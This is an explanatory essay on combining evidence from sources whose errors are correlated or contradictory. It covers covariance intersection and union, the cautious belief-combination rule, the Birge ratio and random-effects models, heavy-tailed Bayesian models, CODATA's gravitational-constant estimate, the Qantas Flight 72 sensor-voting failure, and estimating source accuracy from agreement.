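When sources share only some of their errors, we can calculate how much independent evidence they provide. Suppose k sources estimate the same quantity, and each has an error variance (average squared error) of σ². Let r be the correlation between any two sources' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average adds up k variances and k(k − 1) shared terms of size rσ², then divides by k²:

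variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of n independent sources has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources, the number of independent sources that would carry as much information:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

As k grows, the bottom line gets closer and closer to kr, so n approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation r | 3 sources | 10 sources | Unlimited sources |
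|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The limit exists because averaging only reduces errors that differ between sources. With r = 0.3, we can think of 30% of each source's error variance as shared by all the sources and 70% as its own. Averaging k sources divides the 70% by k but leaves the 30% unchanged.

Ignoring correlation between the sources' errors makes the combined estimate overconfident. Suppose ten altimeters each have a typical error of 100 metres, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3. Software that assumes independence would give the average a typical error of 32 metres, but the real figure is 61. If the errors follow a bell curve, the software's 95% intervals contain the true height only 69% of the time.

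Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low", and that the value of each further source can fall rapidly. In the example with r = 0.3, an eleventh altimeter of the same kind raises the effective number of independent altimeters by only 0.05, from 2.7 to 2.75. An altimeter with completely unrelated errors would raise it to 3.7, more than any number of the original kind could provide. Someone paying for more evidence should therefore look for a source whose errors have different causes, even if it is somewhat less accurate. This matters for panels of language models too, since their errors are often correlated.

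The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate and equally correlated. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, gives a more general solution for known correlations before turning to unknown ones. With this solution, the best estimate can fall outside the range of the readings. Suppose one thermometer has an error variance of 1, another has a variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best combination gives the first a weight of 1.33 and the second a weight of −0.33, for a variance of 0.8. If they read 20 and 23 degrees, the best estimate is 19. The less accurate thermometer exaggerates the error that both share, so when it reads higher than the other, both are probably too high.

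That answer depends on the accuracy of the 0.8 figure. If we estimate the correlation between two sources from 30 past cases, the margin of error is roughly 0.35 either way. With an estimate of 0.3, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to above 0.6, so we could hardly tell whether ten such sources are worth ten independent ones or fewer than two.

### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

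Robots and tracking networks constantly face this problem because their computers exchange estimates. Suppose computer A sends its estimate, with a variance of 1, to computer B, which has no information of its own and sends it back. If A treats the returned copy as new, its variance falls to 0.5, though neither computer has made a new measurement. The variance halves again each time they repeat the exchange. Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck, in *On Optimal Distributed Kalman Filtering in Non-ideal Situations*, point out that loops in a network can make it impossible to separate common data from independent data.

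*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a method called covariance intersection for such cases. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of a single quantity, with variances V₁ and V₂, the formulas are:

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

x = V × [ωx₁/V₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/V₂]

The program chooses ω between 0 and 1 to make V as small as possible. If the estimates were independent, the first formula would be 1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂, and two estimates that each have a variance of 1 would fuse to a variance of 0.5. Under covariance intersection, the variance stays at 1 for any ω.

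The plain average (ω = 0.5) shows why. Its true variance is (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5 if the errors are independent, 0.65 if r = 0.3, and 1 if the errors are identical. Covariance intersection reports the worst case, so it can't understate the error, and fusing an estimate with its own copy doesn't reduce the reported variance. For bell-shaped distributions, the method is the same as geometric pooling, which also leaves a shared opinion unchanged.

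When the sources estimate a single quantity, covariance intersection adopts the variance of the better estimate. It is more useful when the sources are precise about different quantities. Suppose one sensor locates a ship with a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. Assuming the sensors' errors are independent would give 0.9, but 1.8 is still much better than the 9 each sensor has in its weaker direction.

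Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved that when nothing is known about the correlation between two estimates, no other method of weighting them can guarantee a smaller variance. Any method that reports a smaller variance must therefore understate the error in some cases. The proof doesn't extend to three or more estimates, and their three-sensor example suggests that a tighter guarantee may be possible.

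The guarantee also requires that no source's stated variance be too low. If both sources report a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, covariance intersection still returns 1. It would have kept the agencies from counting Curveball's account a hundred times, but it would not have corrected their misplaced trust in the account itself.

Sometimes part of the error is known to be independent, for example because each sensor has its own electronic noise. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) proves that the best possible bound for two estimates then comes from a modified method that allows for shared error only in the doubtful part. Suppose half of each sensor's variance of 1 is independent noise and the other half may be shared. At worst, averaging leaves the shared half at 0.5 and reduces the noise to 0.25, so the bound is 0.75 instead of 1. *Revisiting Split Covariance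 Intersection* (2025) describes such bounds as overpessimistic but computable, and this is true of the whole family of covariance intersection methods.

### When the estimates contradict each other

Covariance intersection handles shared errors, but it assumes that every estimate is sound. If each of the two altimeters that read 0.5 and 7.5 km has a stated typical error of 0.1 km (a variance of 0.01 km²), covariance intersection can return 4 km with the same typical error, although both readings rule out 4 km.

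Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing* Ellipsoid problems, describe a companion method for this situation, called covariance union. It assumes that at least one estimate is sound but that nobody knows which. The combined estimate u must have a variance U large enough to be honest in either case:

U ≥ V₁ + (u − x₁)²

U ≥ V₂ + (u − x₂)²

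For the altimeters, U is smallest when u is halfway, at 4 km. U is then 0.01 + 3.5² = 12.26, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.5 km. A landing program that received "4 km, give or take 3.5" would not release a parachute on that basis.

The program still has to decide when two estimates contradict each other. The usual test divides the squared difference between them by the sum of their variances. For two sound, independent instruments the result averages 1, and here it is 49/0.02 = 2,450. Someone has to choose the threshold above which estimates count as contradictory, and Bochardt and Uhlmann stress that without a threshold, no formula can tell a fault from a rare event.

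A single wide estimate also hides the fact that the craft is near 0.5 or 7.5 km and not in between. Keeping both possibilities open would be more informative, but the number of combinations multiplies with every new ambiguous reading. Julier, Uhlmann and Nicholson, in *A Method for Dealing with Assignment Ambiguity*, tested covariance union in a simulation of a vehicle driving between buildings. Its camera could see landmarks but couldn't tell them apart. They ran each method 50 times and counted how often it lost track of where the vehicle was:

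| Method | Times lost in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Told which landmark it saw | 0 |
| Covariance union of all the candidates | 7 |
| Keep only the most probable interpretation | 11 |
| Assume the closest match | 13 |
| Ignore ambiguous sightings | 18 |

Ignoring doubtful evidence did worst, although it looks like the most cautious policy, because the vehicle went too long without a correction. Covariance union did best of the methods that weren't given the answer, but it failed in one run out of seven. Its guarantee holds only if the true landmark is among the candidates. Julier and colleagues acknowledge that the method that kept the most probable interpretation would have done better if it had carried several forward.

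### A cautious rule for mass functions

Dempster's rule also counts shared evidence twice, as it did with the two X-rays from one session. Denœux designed the cautious rule for sources that are reliable but may overlap.

The cautious rule breaks each mass function into simple pieces. Each piece supports one set of answers and leaves a weight w on the whole list, so a lower weight means stronger support. When two sources support the same set, the cautious rule keeps the smaller weight, whereas Dempster's rule multiplies the two. Each X-ray had a weight of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% belief in meningitis. Dempster's rule raised that to 84%, while the cautious rule leaves it at 60%, however many copies of the X-ray we add.

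The rule is also useful when sources overlap only in part. Suppose two doctors read the same chart, which supports meningitis with a weight of 0.5. Each also runs a separate test, with a weight of 0.8 for the first doctor's test and 0.6 for the second's. The first doctor's overall weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the second's is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

| Method | Weight left on the whole list | Belief in meningitis |
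|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule (counts the chart twice) | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 88% |
| Cautious rule | 0.3 | 70% |
| Chart once, both tests | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 76% |

The cautious rule counts the chart once, as intended, but it also discards the weaker of the two tests. It can't do better because its only inputs are the doctors' final opinions.

The cautious rule needs some mass on the whole list, so we have to discount the doctors in Zadeh's example first. With the 20% discount, it gives meningitis and concussion 0.442 each, a tumour 0.004 and the whole list 0.112. Dempster's rule gave a tumour 0.009 with the same discount. The cautious rule gives a lower figure because it counts the doctors' slight support for a tumour, the only thing they agree on, just once.

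Denœux warns that the cautious rule isn't always as cautious as its name suggests. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses. One doctor puts 0.4 on each of two pairs that include meningitis, such as "meningitis or concussion", and 0.2 on the whole list. Another doctor does the same with the two remaining pairs that include meningitis. Dempster's rule gives meningitis a belief of 64%, but the cautious rule gives it 80%. Mass functions like these can't be broken down into positive pieces of support alone. They also need correction terms, and the cautious rule keeps the smaller number for those too. Denœux says most mass functions used in practice don't have this problem.

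### The price of caution

If the sources are independent, the cautious methods waste most of the sources' information. A hundred independent estimates, each with a variance of 1, should combine to give a variance of 0.01, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1, so the reported typical error is ten times too large. Similarly, if one altimeter justifies an 83% probability that the craft is low, a method that allows for complete copying would keep the probability at 83% however many independent altimeters agreed. If releasing the parachute requires 95%, the craft could never release it.

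Partial knowledge of the correlation can avoid much of this waste. If engineers can justify an upper limit of 0.3 for r, the average of two estimates has a variance of at most 0.65, and the average of a hundred has a variance of at most 0.31. So it is usually worth looking for an upper limit on the correlation before assuming the worst case.

### Tracing where the reports came from

An even better approach is to find out what information the sources share and count it once. Suppose two weather stations each combine the same satellite reading with a reading of their own, and every reading has a variance of 1. Precision, the reciprocal of variance, adds up across independent readings, so each station reports a precision of 2. Assuming the reports are independent gives a combined precision of 4, while covariance intersection gives 2. Someone who knows that the stations share a satellite reading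 can subtract the duplicate to get the correct precision, 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If the stations had used different satellites, the same two reports would have a correct combined precision of 4, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both cases.

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement also need information about which sources depend on each other, because copied sources agree whether or not they are right. In the Curveball case, the WMD Commission found that the agencies had no electronic system for tracking which sources lay behind their finished reports. A warning that another source was a fabricator wasn't attached to his original report either, so analysts had to remember it. A CIA division chief who had heard serious doubts about Curveball thought they were "no big deal" because he assumed that other evidence supported the story.

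Tracing only works if the records are right. Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck simulated 100 sensors tracking an object with an exact method, which requires every sensor to have accurate information about what the others contribute. The calculations assumed that 20 sensors had failed, but only 15 had. Even with more working sensors than assumed, the average error along one axis was 3.8, compared with 0.12 for a central computer that received all the readings. The researchers then developed a correction for the bias.

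How the sources came to share information also matters. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that use the same evidence, sources with the same training, and sources that talk to each other. All three can produce the same correlation but call for different corrections. In one example, two friends, Alex and Jessie, both say there will be a storm tomorrow. The prior probability of a storm is 50%, forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend reports a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Alex's report raises the probability to 68%. Jessie's raises it to 82% if the friends saw separate forecasts and to 76% if they saw the same one. Jessie's report still helps when the forecast is shared, because it makes it less likely that Alex misreported it. But with one shared forecast, no number of friends could raise the probability above 80%.

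Dependence can even make evidence stronger. Pilditch and colleagues describe work by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann on whether to repeat a test with the same device or use a second one. Suppose a device has a 20% chance of being sound, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it reads "positive" at random 20% of the time. If the hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being true, two positives from separate devices raise that to 84%, but two positives from the same device raise it to 88%. A faulty device rarely reads "positive" twice, so the repetition is evidence that the device works. When devices are already fairly trustworthy, using two gives stronger evidence.

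Pilditch and colleagues calculate such effects with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what influences what, with a table of probabilities for each item. These networks can miss shared information when testimony passes from person to person. Suppose we hear only from Danny, who has spoken to Alex and Jessie. The network needs a table of how often Danny predicts a storm, given what the other two said. Pilditch and colleagues use 70% if both predicted one, 30% if neither did and 50% if they disagreed. If Danny predicts a storm, the probability of one is then 57%, whether or not Alex and Jessie saw the same forecast. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that the network can't reflect the shared forecast unless we build its effect into Danny's table.

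That conclusion is too strong, because the equal results come from the particular numbers in the table. Suppose instead that Danny predicts a storm 90% of the time if both friends did and 10% of the time otherwise. The same calculation then gives 72% with separate forecasts and 69% with a shared one, even though the table is the same in both cases.

Their deeper objection still holds. The table has to describe how Danny actually weighs what people say, including whether Danny allows for a shared forecast, and we can't derive that from the network. The network contains only an outsider's expectations about what Danny will say, not Danny's own beliefs. In real social networks, we rarely know who has spoken to whom, and people talk back to those they heard from, which creates loops that standard Bayesian networks don't allow. Simulations of such networks often treat everyone's sources as independent,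 which makes the simulated people more certain than their evidence justifies.

With only three people, the easiest solution is to ask Danny. If Danny says that both friends predicted a storm after reading the same forecast, and we trust that answer, we can use their reports directly and return to 76%.

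## What should be done when measurements disagree by more than their error bars?

Even independent sources can contradict each other, because their error bars may be too small. Suppose two such laboratories measure the same quantity. One reports 0 ± 1 and the other 10 ± 1, where the figure after the ± is the standard error (σ), or typical error. The standard model assumes that errors are normal (they follow a bell curve) and weights each reading by 1/σ². The combined estimate is 5 ± 0.71.

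The combined estimate would have been the same if both laboratories had reported 5 ± 1, because its error bar depends only on the stated errors. But both actual readings are five standard errors away from 5. If the stated errors were right, fewer than two in a trillion pairs of readings would differ by this much.

The model's estimate falls in the middle because a bell curve drops so steeply. The probability density of an error of z standard errors is proportional to e^(−z²/2). If the true value is 5, both readings are off by 5 standard errors, and the exponents add up to −25. If the true value is 0, one reading is exact and the other is off by 10, which gives −50. Under the model, 5 is therefore e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times more probable than 0. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, calls this kind of result an undesirable compromise, since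 it agrees with neither source.

### Widening the error bars

One remedy is to multiply every error bar by the same factor. The factor often comes from the Birge ratio, which takes its name from the physicist Raymond Birge. For n readings, it is:

Q = Σ (reading − mean)² / σ²

Birge ratio = √[Q / (n − 1)]

If the error bars are right, the ratio should be close to 1. Here both readings are five standard errors from the mean, so Q is 25 + 25 = 50 and the ratio is √50, or 7.07. Multiplying the mean's standard error of 0.71 by 7.07 increases it to 5, so the combined estimate is 5 ± 5.

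That reflects the uncertainty far better than 5 ± 0.71, but its estimate of the scatter comes from a single difference. Allowing for this with Student's t distribution, the usual correction for small samples, widens the 95% interval to about −59 to 69. The interval is so wide because two readings give very little information about how large such disagreements usually are.

A random-effects model adds error instead of multiplying it. It assumes that each source has an unknown offset of its own, on top of its stated error, and that these offsets follow a bell curve with variance τ², the between-source variance. A common estimate, with w = 1/σ² for each source, is:

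τ² = [Q − (n − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw]

In the example this is (50 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 49. The variance of each reading rises from 1 to 50, and the average is again 5 ± 5. (Covariance union, which assumed that one of two estimates was sound, would give nearly the same width, 5 ± 5.1.)

The two methods give different answers when the error bars are unequal. Suppose the readings are 0 ± 1 and 10 ± 3. The Birge ratio multiplies both error bars by the same factor, so the more precise reading still counts nine times as much, and the result is 1 ± 3. The random-effects model adds 45 to both variances, which makes the readings almost equally uncertain, and the result is 4.6 ± 5. Anyone who uses the Birge ratio is assuming that precise laboratories underestimate their errors in the same proportion as other laboratories, while anyone who uses the random-effects model is assuming that they are as exposed to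 hidden errors as the others.

The between-source variance can also reflect real differences between the sources. If 0 and 10 are the effects of a drug in two hospitals with different patients, both readings may be right, and 5 estimates the average effect. A third hospital's true effect would then be 5 ± 8.6, because that hospital has its own offset from the average. But if both laboratories are measuring a constant of nature, only one value can be true, and τ is the size of the unexplained errors.

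Both methods also still give a bell curve centred on 5. The curve for 5 ± 5 puts 45% of the probability between 2 and 8, and only 39% within 2 units of one reading or the other. If one laboratory has made a mistake and the other hasn't, more of the probability should be near the two readings than in the middle.

### Letting the model reject a source

A heavy-tailed error model allows for occasional large mistakes. In the Cauchy distribution, for instance, the probability density of an error of size z is proportional to 1/(1 + z²). An error of 10 is then 101 times less probable than no error, whereas under a bell curve it is about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable.

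If we give both readings Cauchy errors with a scale of 1, the resulting distribution has two peaks, near 0.1 and 9.9, and its density at 5 is about a seventh of that at the peaks. About 74% of the probability lies within 2 units of one of the readings, and 19% lies between 2 and 8. Most people would reach the same conclusion, that one laboratory is probably wrong and we don't know which.

If we trust the first laboratory and assume heavy-tailed errors only for the second, the combined estimate is 0.2 ± 1, which in effect excludes the reading of 10. If we swap the assumptions, the estimate is 9.8 ± 1. Gagnon explicitly makes an assumption of this kind, treating the data as trustworthy and using a model in which earlier opinions lose their influence when they conflict with the data.

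A third reading can break the tie. If it is 1 ± 1 and all three readings have Cauchy errors, the main peak is near 0.6 and is 56 times as high as the one near 9.8. The normal model gives 3.7 ± 0.6. The Birge ratio widens the error to ± 3.2 but leaves the estimate at 3.7, a value that none of the three readings supports.

Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, apply the same idea to a well-known baseball example. In the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente had hits in 40.0% of his first 45 attempts, while the average of 18 players was 26.5%. The standard model combined the two and predicted 29.0% for the rest of his season, but he achieved 34.6%. The model moves every player the same fraction of the way to the group average, however exceptional the player. If the group's distribution has moderately heavy tails, the adjustment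 stops growing once a player is far enough from the average. With Cauchy tails, it shrinks toward zero as the gap widens.

That works for Clemente, but it would have worked less well for the three players with the next-best starts. They began with 37.8%, 35.6% and 33.3% and finished with 29.8%, 27.6% and 22.2%, all closer to the group average than to their early figures. So a large conflict may be a good reason to stop compromising between sources, but it doesn't show which one to reject.

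*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of work on when such models reject a source. This work includes proofs that, as a conflict becomes more extreme, certain models wholly or partially reject the less favoured source. The proofs cover simple cases, such as one observation of one unknown, and some models with several unknowns. O'Hagan and Pericchi say that the proofs don't begin to address models as complex as those in routine use.

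The proofs concern extreme conflicts, so they also offer little help with moderate ones. If the readings are 0 and 3, the Cauchy model's density has two peaks, but halfway between them it is only 15% lower than at the peaks. The result is neither a clear compromise between the readings nor a rejection of either one.

Gagnon has since extended the theory to regression, where an analyst estimates several effects at once and has a separate prior opinion about each. Student's t distribution, the most popular heavy-tailed choice, only partly removes the influence of a distant prior opinion, which still affects the estimated uncertainty. A distribution with even heavier tails removes that influence completely. Both distributions fail when the opinion is only slightly wrong but held with extreme confidence.

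If the second laboratory reports 10 ± 0.1 instead of 10 ± 1, and both readings still have Cauchy errors, 91% of the probability ends up on the side nearer 10. A laboratory can therefore pull the combined result toward its own reading by understating its error. Gagnon's solution is a density whose tails are flat beyond a certain point. His theory still requires the prior opinions about different effects to be independent.

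### Medians and trimmed means

A simpler defence is to use a summary that extreme readings can't move very far. The median is the middle reading. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. Suppose five thermometers read 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.3 degrees, and faults then change the highest readings to 1,000 one by one:

| Faulty thermometers | Mean | Trimmed mean (drops one at each end) | Median |
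|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.04 | 10.03 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 208 | 10.03 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 406 | 340 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 604 | 670 | 1,000 |

A method's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of readings that can push its answer arbitrarily far from the truth. With five readings, it is one in five for the mean, two in five for this trimmed mean and three in five for the median. No method that treats all readings alike can do much better than the median, because once most readings are faulty, they look like the good ones.

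The breakdown point only measures how many bad readings it takes to move an estimate arbitrarily far. With two faulty thermometers, the median is the highest of the three sound readings, so the faults still affect which sound reading we use. If a fault adds only half a degree, the median may not reveal it. The median also wastes some information when every source is sound. With three normally distributed readings, its typical error is 16% larger than the mean's.

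Neither method helps with the original two readings, 0 and 10. Their median is 5 by the usual convention, and trimming one reading from each end leaves none.

### The gravitational constant

Newton's gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of the attraction between any two masses. Physicists have measured it for more than two centuries, but their results still disagree because gravity between objects small enough to fit in a laboratory is so weak. The values below are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

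*CODATA recommended values of the fundamental physical constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the official treatment. For its 2022 value of the gravitational constant, CODATA, an international scientific committee on data, combined 16 measurements ranging from 6.67191 to 6.67559 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). The weighted mean would have had a standard error of about 0.00004, but one measurement, by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France, was 7.75 of its own standard errors above the mean, and another was 6.80 below it.

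CODATA requires every measurement to lie within 2 standard errors of the recommended value. The most extreme measurement was 7.75 standard errors away, so CODATA multiplied all 16 error bars by an expansion factor of 3.9, roughly 7.75/2. The result was 6.67430(15), where the brackets give the uncertainty in the last two digits, ±0.00015. One measurement therefore determined the factor, whereas the Birge ratio uses all of them. Kumar (2026) calculates that ratio as 3.61 in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*. Removing the extreme BIPM value lowers it only to 3.07, so the disagreement doesn't come from one laboratory alone.

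Multiplying every error bar by the same factor leaves the relative weights unchanged, so three of the 16 experiments still carry nearly two-thirds of the total weight. The random-effects formula above would reduce their share to about a quarter. It gives roughly 6.6740 ± 0.0002 for the same 16 values if we ignore three correlations between them. The two methods produce error bars of similar size, but their central values differ by about twice that size. Kumar finds that multiplying the error bars fits the 16 values somewhat better than adding a fixed amount, but warns that this doesn't show that the laboratories' errors are proportional to their error bars.

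*Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) calls the hidden part of the error "dark uncertainty". One way to look for its cause was to repeat one of the experiments. The BIPM had measured G with two generations of a torsion balance, a device that measures a tiny force by how far it twists a thin strip. According to *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*, the two results agreed but were significantly higher than other researchers' results. Their agreement was weak support for the higher value, because the same institution had built both balances. In 2016 the BIPM shipped the second balance to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

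Stephan Schlamminger, who led the NIST experiment, worried about unconsciously steering the result towards the French value. He asked a colleague to subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses, and to seal the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened it in 2022 but realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He finally opened it at a conference in July 2024, and his team published the result in April 2026. According to NIST, it was 6.67387, which is 0.0235% below the BIPM result. (The abstract in NIST's publication database, for Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020 instead, and a gap of 0.0281%.)

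The NIST and BIPM results differ by about ten times the BIPM's stated standard error, although both teams used the same balance. The NIST value is 2.9 of CODATA's widened error bars below CODATA's value of 6.67430, or 1.7 combined standard errors below it if we include an uncertainty of 0.0002 in the NIST result. So CODATA's widened error bar was a reasonable guide to where the next measurement might fall, unlike the BIPM's own error bar.

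Kumar tested this more formally, leaving out the earlier BIPM result from the same balance. The new readings are extremely improbable with the original error bars, and they remain so if we widen only the historical ones. If we widen everyone's error bars about threefold, including NIST's, readings at least this far out would occur about 38% of the time. Widening the error bars this way means accepting that laboratories measuring G tend to understate their errors about threefold, and it accounts for the new readings only if we apply it to the newest laboratory too.

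NIST's own readings support that admission. The team measured G with copper and sapphire masses, using two methods for each material: letting the balance twist freely and holding it still with a voltage. NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but the four values Kumar lists run from 6.67264 to 6.67402. Their Birge ratio is 2.89, so the results from this one apparatus were almost as inconsistent as those from different laboratories around the world.

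Widening error bars doesn't identify the mistake. It applies equally to good and bad measurements, and it can't reveal an effect that every laboratory overlooked, because their results would then agree. CODATA's treatment of hydrogen shows another drawback. Six of 29 measured frequencies were too far from their expected values, so CODATA multiplied the uncertainties of about 60 pieces of data by 1.7, even though four of the six had almost no influence on the result. Mohr and colleagues call the situation problematic and ask researchers to re-examine the old measurements.

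Finding the cause of a disagreement takes a hypothesis and usually another experiment. Mohr and colleagues mention a test that found stray magnetic fields were unlikely to have affected the BIPM results. In *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant using the BIPM Torsion Balance*, Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2024) report a gas pressure effect that had hampered their earlier measurements.

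In the NIST readings, Kumar found that letting the balance twist freely always gave a slightly higher twisting force than holding it still. The difference was about the same for copper and sapphire, although gravity pulled on the copper more than twice as hard. That suggests a small, overlooked constant force rather than a calibration error, which would grow with the pull. Moving the masses closer together would test this, because doubling the pull would halve a constant error as a share of the total but leave a calibration error's share unchanged. Kumar hasn't identified what the force might be, and the pattern rests on four differences from one apparatus.

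### Voting among aircraft sensors

Pilots can't spend years finding out which sensor is wrong, so engineers install several sensors on an aircraft and program its computers to follow the majority. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

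*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, traces the accident to a faulty data unit and a gap in the method for combining readings. The aircraft had three such units, and for most measurements the flight computers used the median of the three. They made an exception for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because one sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be wrong too.

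The computers therefore averaged the left-hand sensor and one of the right-hand sensors, and used the median of all three only as a check. If either of the two strayed too far from the median, the computers reused their last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted one new average without comparing the three readings. They ignored a sensor for the rest of the flight if it stayed wrong for more than a second, but not if it had a shorter spike.

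On Flight 72, the faulty unit produced one spike that started the 1.2-second wait and another that was present when the wait ended. In Airbus's reconstruction, the computer averaged a false 50.6° with a correct 2.3° and got 26°. Neither source supported that value, just as neither supported the 5 in the laboratory example. The computer treated 26° as a sign that the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch.

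The median would have stayed close to 2.3°, but Airbus had good reason to distrust a simple vote. During a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong at the same time, and an earlier version of the method rejected the correct sensor. The engineers added the 1.2-second wait when they redesigned the method, but their checks missed that two well-timed spikes could get past it. The new version was still very reliable by ordinary standards, since Flight 72 was the only known case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus has since redesigned it again.

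Voting also needs at least three sources, because two that disagree leave no majority, as on Schiaparelli. A system of three has the same problem once it has rejected one source. After the accident, Airbus reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and found some minor weaknesses, all in situations where one of the three units was already out of action.

A majority can also share a fault, including in votes among language models. Airbus knew that if two units failed in the same way at the same time, the computers would reject the unit that was still correct. It put the chance of this below one in a billion per flight hour. Such estimates depend heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects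 both sensors, such as ice, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours.

Backup computers didn't protect Flight 72 either. After the first dive, the aircraft's self-checks switched control of the elevators, the surfaces that control its pitch, from the first of its three main flight computers to another. That computer used the same method and commanded a second dive less than three minutes after the first. Each computer had two channels that checked each other and ran software written by different teams, but both teams had worked from the same specification, which contained the gap.

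## Can a source's reliability be learned without knowing the right answers?

Most of the methods described so far require some idea of how reliable each source is. But a hospital may have thousands of test results, or a website thousands of user ratings, without anyone knowing which are correct, so nobody can count the errors. Statisticians can still estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree with each other. These estimates are good if the sources make their mistakes independently, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

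### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose sources A, B and C answer the same long list of yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". They are conditionally independent, and each is as likely to be wrong when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no". We code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and give each source a score a, which is twice its accuracy minus 1. A perfect source has a = 1 and a guesser has a = 0. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use the following relation:

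average of (A's answer × B's answer) = a(A) × a(B)

To see why the equation holds, we can multiply each source's answer by the true answer. The result is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, and its average is a. When we multiply A's result by B's, the true answer appears twice. Its square is always 1, so it drops out, and we can calculate the left-hand side without knowing the true answer.

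Three sources give three such equations, one for each pair. Writing AB for the average product of A's and B's answers, the solution for A is:

a(A) = √(AB × AC / BC)

If all three sources are 80% accurate, A and B are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They agree on 68% and disagree on 32%, so their average product is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The other pairs give the same figure, so each a is √(0.36 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80%. The same calculation works when the sources aren't equally good. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then A is 90% accurate, B 80% and C 70%.

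Two sources aren't enough, because an average product of 0.36 could come from two sources that are 80% accurate or from one at 95% and one at 70%. Even with three, the equations can't distinguish sources that are right 80% of the time from sources that are wrong 80% of the time. *Embroid* (2023) resolves this by assuming that every source does better than chance. The assumption of symmetric errors also matters, because two sources that always answer "no" would agree every time and appear to be perfect.

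When the assumptions hold, we can estimate A's accuracy fairly well without checking the answers. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 if we had the correct answers.

### The Dawid-Skene method

The best-known method of this kind doesn't need symmetric errors or balanced questions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised it for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. It works as follows:

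1. Guess the correct answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and draw up an error table for each source, showing how often it gives each reply when each answer is true. Also count how common each true answer is.
3. Use these figures in Bayes' theorem to calculate a new probability for each possible answer to each question.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the figures no longer change.

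Each of the three 80% sources agrees with the majority on 84% of questions. This overestimates its accuracy, because its own vote helps decide the majority. Step 3 then gives unanimous answers a 99% probability of being correct and two-to-one majority answers 84%. Recounting with these probabilities lowers the estimated accuracy to 81.1%, the next round lowers it to 80.3%, and the estimate settles at 80%.

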